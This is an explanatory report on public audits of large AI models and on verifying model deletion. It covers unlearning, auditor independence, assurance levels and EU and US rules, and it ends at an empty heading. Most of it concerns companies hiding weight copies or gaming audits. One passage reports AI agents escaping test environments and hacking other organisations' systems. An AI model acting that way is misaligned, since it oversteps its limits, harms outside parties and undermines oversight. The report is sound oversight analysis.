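# Public audits of large AI models and how to check that a model has been deleted

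## What is a public audit, and what does it mean to delete a model?

A public audit of an AI model is a formal check of the model, or of the company that made it, by a public body or someone acting under its authority. Such an audit may have to establish whether a company has deleted a model, or removed certain data from it, as a regulator ordered. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the models it had developed from its users' photos and videos. The company, which also traded as Paravision, told the trade news site Biometric Update that its latest face-recognition model used none of those users' data. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, as proof of deletion, and nobody outside the company and the agency could check whether it was true.

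### What a model consists of

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. The large language models behind chatbots are the main example. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing Large Language Models* that one organisation typically trains and releases such a model and others then adapt it. Firms that never handled the original training data can therefore end up with copies or adaptations of the model.

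Training turns data into numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the usual design: layers of simple connected units, with a number called a weight setting the strength of each connection. During training the model receives an example and produces an output. An algorithm then measures how wrong the output was and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. For a single weight, the rule in its simplest form is

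new weight = old weight − (step size × slope),

where the slope is the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows. Developers of leading models repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What they have at the end is a file of weights. Whoever holds a copy of that file can run the model, and running it requires none of the training data.

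That is why deleting the training data doesn't change the model. Suppose a "model" is just the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. Deleting the 9 from the data leaves the 5 unchanged. To remove its effect, someone has to average 2 and 4 again, which gives 3. With an average, there is a shortcut, which is to subtract 9 from the total of 15 and divide by 2. A large neural network has no such easy shortcut. The size of each adjustment during training depends on the current weights, which all the earlier examples have shaped, so each example affects every later adjustment. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no clean way to find a training example in the weights and delete it, as one would delete an entry in a database.

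A developer also usually has more than one file of weights. During training, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. It may later make derived models by training the original further on new data, merging it with another model or compressing it. It may also use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the original's outputs. The student can have a different design and share no weights with the original, yet still reproduce much of what the original learned from its data. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the downloaded copies.

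### Audits, evaluations and red teams

An audit is a check against a stated standard that ends in a verdict. Mökander and colleagues describe it as a systematic and independent process in which the auditor gathers and weighs evidence about what an organisation did or what its product is like, then reports the result to the people concerned.

Usage varies, though. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" to include exploratory testing and monitoring as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates these activities. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a model or its maker, and verification as confirming whether one specific claim is true. The stricter vocabulary suits deletion better, because a regulator that has ordered a deletion wants to know whether it happened, and a measurement with no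 pass mark cannot establish that.

A company might be ordered to remove one newspaper's articles from a language model. An evaluation could measure how often the model completes sentences from those articles word for word. In a red-team exercise, skilled people would try any method they could find to get the model to reproduce the articles. In an internal review, the company's own privacy staff would check its deletion records. An auditor could use the results of all three, but would then compare them with the wording of the order and report whether the company had complied.

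Red-teaming can find failures that nobody thought to put on a checklist, because the testers search creatively. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson from penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a computer system. When testers find nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because it depends on how skilled they were and how long they searched.

### Who the auditor is

Stein and colleagues sort auditors by their distance from the developer. The developer's own staff, who do internal audits, are the closest. Outsiders whom the developer selects or pays come next. Independent outsiders are the furthest away, and they include public bodies, the auditors those bodies appoint, academics and civil-society groups.

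A third-party audit is done by someone independent of the developer. An outside firm that depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such ties. A public audit is a third-party audit done by a public body, or by someone who acts under that body's authority and answers to it. A university group that tests a chatbot on its own initiative is a third party, but its work is not a public audit, and it has no power to demand documents.

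Civil servants can leave some steps of a public audit to other organisations. Stein and colleagues split an audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. A regulator might, for instance, hire a private laboratory to run the tests and then judge the evidence itself.

"Public" here refers to authority, and the results of a public audit need not be published in full. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to release summaries or redacted reports to outsiders, while company boards and sometimes regulators see the full text. Some secrecy is hard to avoid when auditing a deletion, because a full report could expose the records that somebody wanted deleted.

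### What the auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor can put inputs into a model and read the outputs, as any chatbot user can. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights and the model's internal activity as it runs, and can train the model further to see the result. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) places several levels of grey-box access in between, where the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

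They add a fourth category, outside-the-box access, for material about the model that is not in the model: training data, source code, documentation, and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues instead count training data as part of white-box access. The separate category is more useful for checking deletion, because so much of the evidence would belong to it. An auditor cannot tell from a single set of weights how many checkpoints a company saved, or which later models it built from a given one. Brundage and colleagues list checkpoint histories and records of computing use among the things an auditor might ask for.

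Companies usually combine a model with other software, including filters that block certain outputs. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with black-box access cannot study such a filter separately from the model. If the newspaper's articles no longer appear, the auditor cannot tell whether the company changed the model or added a filter.

If an auditor with white-box access takes away a copy of the weights, there is one more copy to delete. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that would avoid this, which they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the system but cannot copy its weights.

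### Three things called deletion

In the simplest sense, deletion means erasing stored training data. The company deletes the photos, messages or articles from its servers and backups, along with any data it computed from them and stored separately, such as the numbers that face-recognition software uses to represent a face. An auditor would have to show that no copy of the listed data remains in any storage the company controls. This kind of deletion doesn't change the model, so a company can comply fully and still sell a model it trained on the data.

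Unlearning goes further and changes the model. It aims to remove the influence of a chosen part of the training data, the forget set, from the weights while keeping the influence of the rest, the retain set. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks a face-recognition service to forget them. Deleting the stored records does not erase their influence on the model, which takes a separate step. The surest method is exact retraining, which means training the model again in the same way without the forget set. This is often too expensive for the largest models, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods that alter the existing weights. An auditor would have to show that the forget set no longer influences the model in use, usually by comparing it with a model that was never trained on that data.

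A company can train a model to avoid certain outputs, or filter them, without removing the data's influence on the model. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression. People often mistake it for unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues insist that it is no substitute for removal. Removing data also doesn't guarantee that the unwanted output will stop. A developer could remove a phone number from the training data, retrain from scratch, and find that the new model still sometimes produces the number, because it has learned from other examples what phone numbers look like. The presence or absence of an unwanted output therefore doesn't prove whether the data still influences the model. The law in question determines whether a company must remove the data's influence or suppress the output, and Bogen and colleagues allow that suppression may be enough in some cases. An auditor needs to know which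 one the order requires before choosing a test.

The most drastic sense is model destruction, which means deleting every copy of a model's weights, and of its derived models where the order covers them. An auditor would have to show that no copy survives anywhere that someone could still run it. Once a model is destroyed, there is no need to check whether particular data still influences it, but everything else the model learned is lost too. That loss is one reason for the interest in unlearning. Some researchers read the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as applying to trained models as well as to data. Bogen and colleagues reply that deleting a whole model because one person asked would probably stretch the right too far, since the model also rests on data from thousands of others.

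A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can destroy a model but keep the photos and train a replacement on them, or retrain without the forget set but leave the old checkpoint on a backup server. An order that says only "delete the data" doesn't make clear which of these the company must do, so it is also unclear what an audit should check.

### Showing that something is gone

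In all three senses, the auditor has to establish that something is absent. A single surviving copy shows that a company failed to delete a model, so finding empty disks is not enough unless the auditor has good reason to think there were no others. This is a case of what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem, which is to confirm that a company has told the auditor about every relevant system and training run, and anything else that matters. They regard it as the central task of verification at the highest levels of assurance, where the auditor has to rule out deception as well as honest mistakes.

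Outsiders may have little information for checking that a model has been deleted. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), the face-recognition company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC's settlement was with OkCupid, and the agency did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted, and without that number an auditor could not tell whether all of them had been accounted for.

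To check that stored data or weights have been deleted, an auditor can in principle list the places where they might be, such as servers, cloud accounts, laptops and business partners' systems, and look for them in each. Unlearning can't be checked this way, because the model still exists and the influence of the forget set was never in any one place. The natural comparison is with a model trained without the forget set, but usually nobody has trained one, because the purpose of unlearning is to avoid that expense.

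Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company updates its systems, and they propose that findings lapse when their assumptions stop being true. With deletion, updates are less of a worry than the possibility that the model is restored. A copy of the weights on a disconnected drive stays usable, so a company that kept one could load it again after the auditor had left.

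## Who should audit large models: governments, private firms or independent researchers?

A company that wanted to keep a copy of a deleted model would prefer a lenient auditor, so it matters who picks the auditor and who pays. Most audit proposals combine public bodies, private firms and independent researchers. Nearly all of these proposals concern the safety of models in use and need some changes before they can be used to check a deletion.

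### Early proposals

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani and colleagues coined the term *foundation model* and recommended auditing such models during a staged release, while the developer is still gradually opening the model to users. They expected companies to keep their commercial models to themselves, and thought nobody should release a model trained on private data such as medical records. So they suggested that the developer or an intermediary run an interface that would let auditors query the model, obtain its gradients (the slopes that training uses to adjust the weights) and consult the training data. They reasoned that a larger and more varied group of researchers would find more of a model's biases and security flaws.

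Developers decide who can audit their models unless the law requires otherwise. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that developers may give access only to auditors they favour, who might be less likely to expose embarrassing failures. It recommends that governments consider mandatory audits for large and potentially dangerous models.

Researchers can sometimes get results without anyone's permission. Mökander and colleagues cite a study of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. The software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and all the providers quickly improved their software after the study came out. This kind of test needs only photos and the software's answers, whereas most of the evidence that a model has been deleted is inside the company.

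In their own proposal, Mökander and colleagues leave open who should audit and concentrate on what to audit. They want audits at three layers:

- A governance audit examines the company: its procedures, its incentives and who is responsible for what. It also creates a documentary trail of how the company developed the model.
- A model audit tests the model after its initial training, before anyone adapts it. The auditor looks at qualities such as performance, robustness, truthfulness and how easily someone could extract training data.
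- An application audit examines a product built on the model. The auditor checks that its purpose is legal and fits the model's intended uses, then monitors its effects on people.

Governance auditors need access to facilities, documents and staff, while model auditors need the same technical access as the developer. Application auditors can often work from inputs and outputs alone. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory for every provider of large language models, and use application audits more selectively. Different organisations could carry out the three types of audit, since few have the skills for all of them.

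Suppose again that a regulator has ordered a company to remove a newspaper's articles from its model. A governance auditor would ask whether the company knows where all its checkpoints are, and a model auditor would test whether the articles still influence the weights. An application auditor could check only whether a particular product still reproduces the articles. A regulator that commissioned only application audits could easily miss an old checkpoint.

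Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) make the broadest case for letting outsiders examine models in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*. They treat AI governance as partly an information problem, because users, civil society and policymakers need reliable facts about a model that its developer may have reasons to withhold. They cite the tobacco industry, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, as a precedent. They use "external scrutiny" to mean examination by government agencies, academics, nonprofits or private companies, and say it requires access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise.

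By a "searching attitude", Anderljung and colleagues mean that outsiders should hunt for problems nobody has listed. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only during regulators' tests, and a developer could game a fixed set of AI tests in a similar way. For scrutiny to be independent, they say, the developer must give up some control over four things: who the scrutineers are and how they are paid, what they examine and how, what access they get, and what happens to their findings. A company under a deletion order would keep control of all four if it hired its own auditor, drew up the list of servers to search, issued the passwords and could veto the report.

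In 2023, 15 leading AI companies signed voluntary White House commitments that called for external red-teaming, as Anderljung and colleagues note. In March 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* that federal agencies require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems where needed.

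### Which audits need a public body?

Stein and colleagues approached the question by looking at who audits other high-risk industries. They compared nine regimes, eight American and one European. These included aircraft certification, medical software approval, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, radio device authorisation and financial audits of companies.

One study found that public bodies do more of the auditing where "criticality" is high and a few firms dominate the market. Criticality combines how uncertain the risks are, how badly third parties could be hurt, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges the auditors.

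From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a procedure for deciding who should do a given audit:

1. Assess its criticality. If this is high, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. Developers should select their own auditors only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, expertise and access, or could build them efficiently. A high volume of audits that require no sensitive information favours private firms.
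3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit. Public bodies can have legal mandates and security clearances, but their resources are inflexible. Private auditors are more flexible and specialised, but less independent if the developer selects them.

Applied to advanced AI, the procedure would directly involve public bodies in model tests that bear on critical risks such as national security, need grey-box or white-box access, and expose sensitive information. A private market would handle governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Public bodies would accredit the private auditors and set quality standards, with consequences for failing to meet them. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so a public body may have few enough audits to manage.

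A deletion audit would probably be split too. A private firm under public oversight could review the company's deletion procedures, since this resembles a governance audit. Searching the company's storage for surviving weights, or examining a model for traces of personal data, is expensive and exposes secrets, so a public body or its appointee should do that part.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to audit large AI models. For other industries, they divided the number of public staff who do audit work by the industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the US generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation has about 1,820 such staff and revenue of $63 billion, or 29 people per billion dollars, which gives roughly 720 for AI. The same calculation gives about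 160 based on medical devices and well over a thousand based on nuclear cybersecurity, though the nuclear figure is scaled up from only 36 people in a very small industry.

These results are so far apart that the estimate shows little except that a small office would not be enough. Stein and colleagues call it a rough first approximation and concede that an industry's revenue need not match its demand for audits. They also estimated the work from the bottom up. If criticality is high, expert red-teaming of a single model could take 10 to 100 people a month, while reviewing a developer's quality-management system would take one to three people two to eight weeks.

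The argument has two larger problems. Stein and colleagues' case studies record how industries divide the work, but they did not directly measure whether the resulting audits were any good. It is also unclear where AI belongs among the nine cases. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages criticality with market and skill factors, company accounting scores 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on what one assumes about its risks, so someone who thinks those risks are modest can follow the same procedure and conclude that most auditors should be private.

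The case for public auditors is more robust for checking deletion than for other audits, because it depends less on forecasts of what AI will do. Verifying that a model has been deleted is expensive and involves sensitive information, even if the model is harmless.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors a larger role. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by third parties, who use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

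They doubt that most governments can recruit and retain enough specialists or keep up with the companies. They also don't want any single institution to hold too much power over AI, and governments will already regulate it and use it for national security. But they reject a purely private system because it could end up producing only the appearance of compliance. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent or misleading audits.

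The audit covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of checking a firm's best-known system and assuming the rest are similar "portfolio blindness". A developer may have many checkpoints, internal research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and weights it has transferred to a customer's data centre. Brundage and colleagues worry about unexamined risks in these models, but copies of a model that a regulator has ordered deleted could also be among them.

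Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; the company's written statements; some internal documents and interviews | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
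| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
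| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts what the company says. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms the model being audited is the one in use, but still assumes nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3 the auditor accounts for the company's computing use to find major undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat, and its methods include rewards for whistleblowers and destructive tests on samples of hardware.

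Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits from AAL-3 upwards. They think government involvement is probably necessary at AAL-4, the top level, where their mostly private scheme is therefore closer to what Stein and colleagues propose.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither is strong enough to catch a company determined to cheat on a deletion. An AAL-1 audit that accepted the company's list of copies would add little to the sworn statement that the FTC required from Everalbum. An AAL-2 audit might catch a careless company that forgot a backup. To rule out a deliberately hidden copy, a regulator would need something like AAL-3 or AAL-4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought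 AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but were uncertain about both dates.

### Accountants and nuclear inspectors

Financial auditing is the usual precedent for private audits of AI models. Large companies routinely show outside accountants highly confidential records, and the accountants publish an opinion that investors rely on. Brundage and colleagues see this as evidence that professional auditors can review confidential information without leaking it. They also admire the separation of roles, in which the company prepares its statements and the auditor checks them.

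Auditors have a much worse record of detecting fraud. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting its client, and was auditing work it had helped to design. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The board's inspections continue to raise concerns about box-ticking. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", though many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate deception.

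This gap is serious for deletion audits, because they have to find any hidden copies. An accountant who doubts a company's cash balance can also ask the bank, but when a company stores weights on its own machines, an AI auditor may find no outsider with a matching record.

Nuclear inspection is one possible model for AI audits. In the nuclear cybersecurity regime that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies judge the evidence and can demand information for random inspections. Brundage and colleagues note that US nuclear regulation also uses embedded inspectors, who have at least as much access to information as ordinary employees. They suggest the same arrangement as a low-tech way to monitor AI companies continuously.

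But nuclear inspectors work with mature rules and large, fixed installations. The cybersecurity standards relevant to a nuclear plant run to more than 2,000 pages, while many AI standards are still in draft. A model is also much easier to remove than a reactor, and Brundage and colleagues worry about someone leaving a data centre with a model's weights on a USB stick. An inspector at an AI company could watch staff erase a model without knowing that someone had taken a copy a year earlier.

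### Objections and replies

There may be too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations, including government institutes, have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They propose training academics to do audit work, accrediting auditors, and letting a lead auditor hire specialists for particular tasks. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts. These measures would help, but many of the experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, and let other team members hold them if they disclose it. The shortage is also a weaker argument for private auditing than it seems, because private firms would recruit from the same small group, although they can pay more.

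Another complaint is that the standards are immature. If a regulator writes detailed rules now, developers may learn to satisfy them without becoming any safer, and the rules may be out of date within months. If the rules are loose, companies can shop around for an auditor with convenient methods. Brundage and colleagues would fix the general goals and let the methods change, under an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB. Anderljung and colleagues also want standards to set objectives and leave the methods open. In a deletion case, a clearly written order can set the objective, but it is hard to agree on a test that shows whether the company has met it.

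Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Small companies might abandon a product rather than pay. The usual reply is to match the depth of the audit to the risk, and Brundage and colleagues expect automation to bring some costs down. They also point out that if audits are voluntary, careless companies gain an advantage by avoiding the expense that careful ones bear, which is a reason to make audits compulsory. Stein and colleagues would fund audits from a mix of public money and industry fees. When a deletion has been ordered, it seems reasonable to charge the company for the audit, provided the regulator chooses the auditor.

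Companies reasonably fear that auditors will leak their weights or trade secrets, and leaked weights could also help criminals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, that no single auditor see everything, and that leaks carry legal penalties. Stein and colleagues would require security clearances for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models. Most of these precautions are ordinary practice when one company examines another before buying it. In a deletion audit, though, an auditor who works only on the company's own machines also has to establish that those machines provide complete information.

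Public authority doesn't prevent capture, where the auditor comes to serve the company's interests. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The Boeing employees who did this work were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management.

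One remedy is to stop the audited company from paying the auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry-wide levy, but they find little evidence about which works best and recommend none of them yet. They also want waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms, and an oversight board with many members from outside both industries. Anderljung and colleagues suggest having several independent teams examine the same model and rewarding those that find flaws.

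All of these safeguards depend on a regulator that can recognise a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that overseers without their own technical expertise can become rubber stamps. Stein and colleagues think public bodies build that expertise by doing audits themselves, which is a good reason for them to do some of the testing even where a private firm could do it more cheaply.

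## What do current laws and bills require?

In the European Union, a public body can already examine a large AI model without the developer's agreement. Illinois will make the largest developers pay for private audits from 2028, while California and New York require them to publish safety information but not to undergo an audit. Two proposals in the US Congress for national audits would override much of this state legislation. These laws and proposals mainly concern the safety of models that companies are building or using, so any use they have for checking a deletion is mostly incidental.

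The US state laws and the main bill in Congress apply to "frontier" models, which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

| Instrument | Covered developers | Audit and access | Published documents | Main sanctions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Evaluation by the European Commission or its experts; access can include weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | No duty to publish the evaluation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers apply since August 2, 2026 |
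| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | No audit | Safety framework; transparency reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | No audit | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Yearly compliance audit by a private firm, with access to the materials it reasonably needs | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit report | $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
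| California AB 1 (Assure Act) | Frontier developers; strictest duties above $100 million a year in research spending | Evaluators assigned by the state and embedded in the company | Builds on SB 53 | Emergency orders, including suspension of a model | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Twice-yearly verification by federally licensed organisations | Safety framework; reports before new releases | $1 million a day | Discussion draft |
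| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Three tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Yearly compliance audit; the top tier also needs a licensed verifier with access to records, staff and systems | Summaries and redacted reports | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Referred to House committees in July 2026 |

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that largely matches foundation models. Providers have further duties if their models could cause what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can request documents, examine a model and restrict the model's sale.

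Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, including where the training data came from, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of the whole system, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how the company trained it. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine, but the Commission still relies on the company's own account.

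Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can do this to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its testing and safeguards before requesting access. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

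The article mentions access through an API, an interface that lets other software query the model, and through other technical means "including source code", but it doesn't mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lets the Commission request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access can include everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' work, which should make it harder for a company to tailor a model to the tests.

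In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is white-box access plus some of the evidence outside the model. But the access has to suit each evaluation's aims, so the Commission can't routinely demand weights.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or from the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Recent work for an AI company doesn't automatically exclude an expert. The company can object to an expert but can't choose one, which meets one of Anderljung and colleagues' main conditions for independent scrutiny.

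Neither text requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings. A company facing a fine can see the documents behind the preliminary findings, with other people's secrets redacted, and has at least 21 days to respond.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access or ignores a requested measure up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

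Article 92 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page, and so have the fines. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

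The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover such testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the exemption ended when an agent reached a real system, and the companies could reply that they had intended only a simulation. The outcome could also affect deletion audits, because a company's unreleased checkpoints might fall under the same exemption.

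### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, reports that developers with revenue of $500 million or more must write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. A framework sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk, which is broadly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage.

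An earlier version of California's SB 53 required a yearly third-party audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The bill delayed the start of the audits to give the small audit industry time to grow, but the legislature later dropped the requirement. SB 53 still requires large developers to publish a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which is a much lighter duty than hiring an auditor.

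Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither California's law nor New York's amended RAISE Act has an equivalent requirement, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as versions of the same regulatory template. Under SB 315, developers with revenue above $500 million must undergo an audit every year from January 1, 2028. A company that passes the revenue threshold later has 90 days to comply.

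The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed sets out how the audit works:

1. The developer hires a third party with experience of frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
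3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for the report, but the Senate's text lets the company redact their copy too. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The law therefore requires a third-party audit, but hardly a public one, since the auditor answers mainly to the company. Of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, it looks closest to AAL-1, the lowest. The law guarantees access to "materials" and doesn't expressly mention weights, staff or computer systems.

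California has started to regulate AI auditors, though it does not yet require frontier developers to hire them. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The register must exist by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

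Virginia's legislature has asked a state commission to recommend a law for licensing AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey, makes a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. It argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and that mandatory transparency holds companies to their safety commitments. But disclosure works badly if companies can decide that an event doesn't have to be reported. The *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) page from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that it's unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows about AI agents escaping control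 came from companies' voluntary reports.

California legislator Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the Assure Act, on December 7, 2026. The bill would place evaluators chosen by the state inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research. These evaluators would resemble the nuclear regulator's resident inspectors much more than the auditors in the Illinois law. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally and before releasing it. They would also have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

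The bill would let the California Office of Emergency Services order a company to disclose information about an incident. The office could also suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The same article describes a companion proposal, SB 27, which would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they allocate their computing resources, subject to independent verification. These reports could help an auditor check whether a company is still running or retraining a model it claimed to have deleted. They would be less useful for finding an idle copy on a disk, since storing weights takes almost no computing power.

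### The bills in Congress

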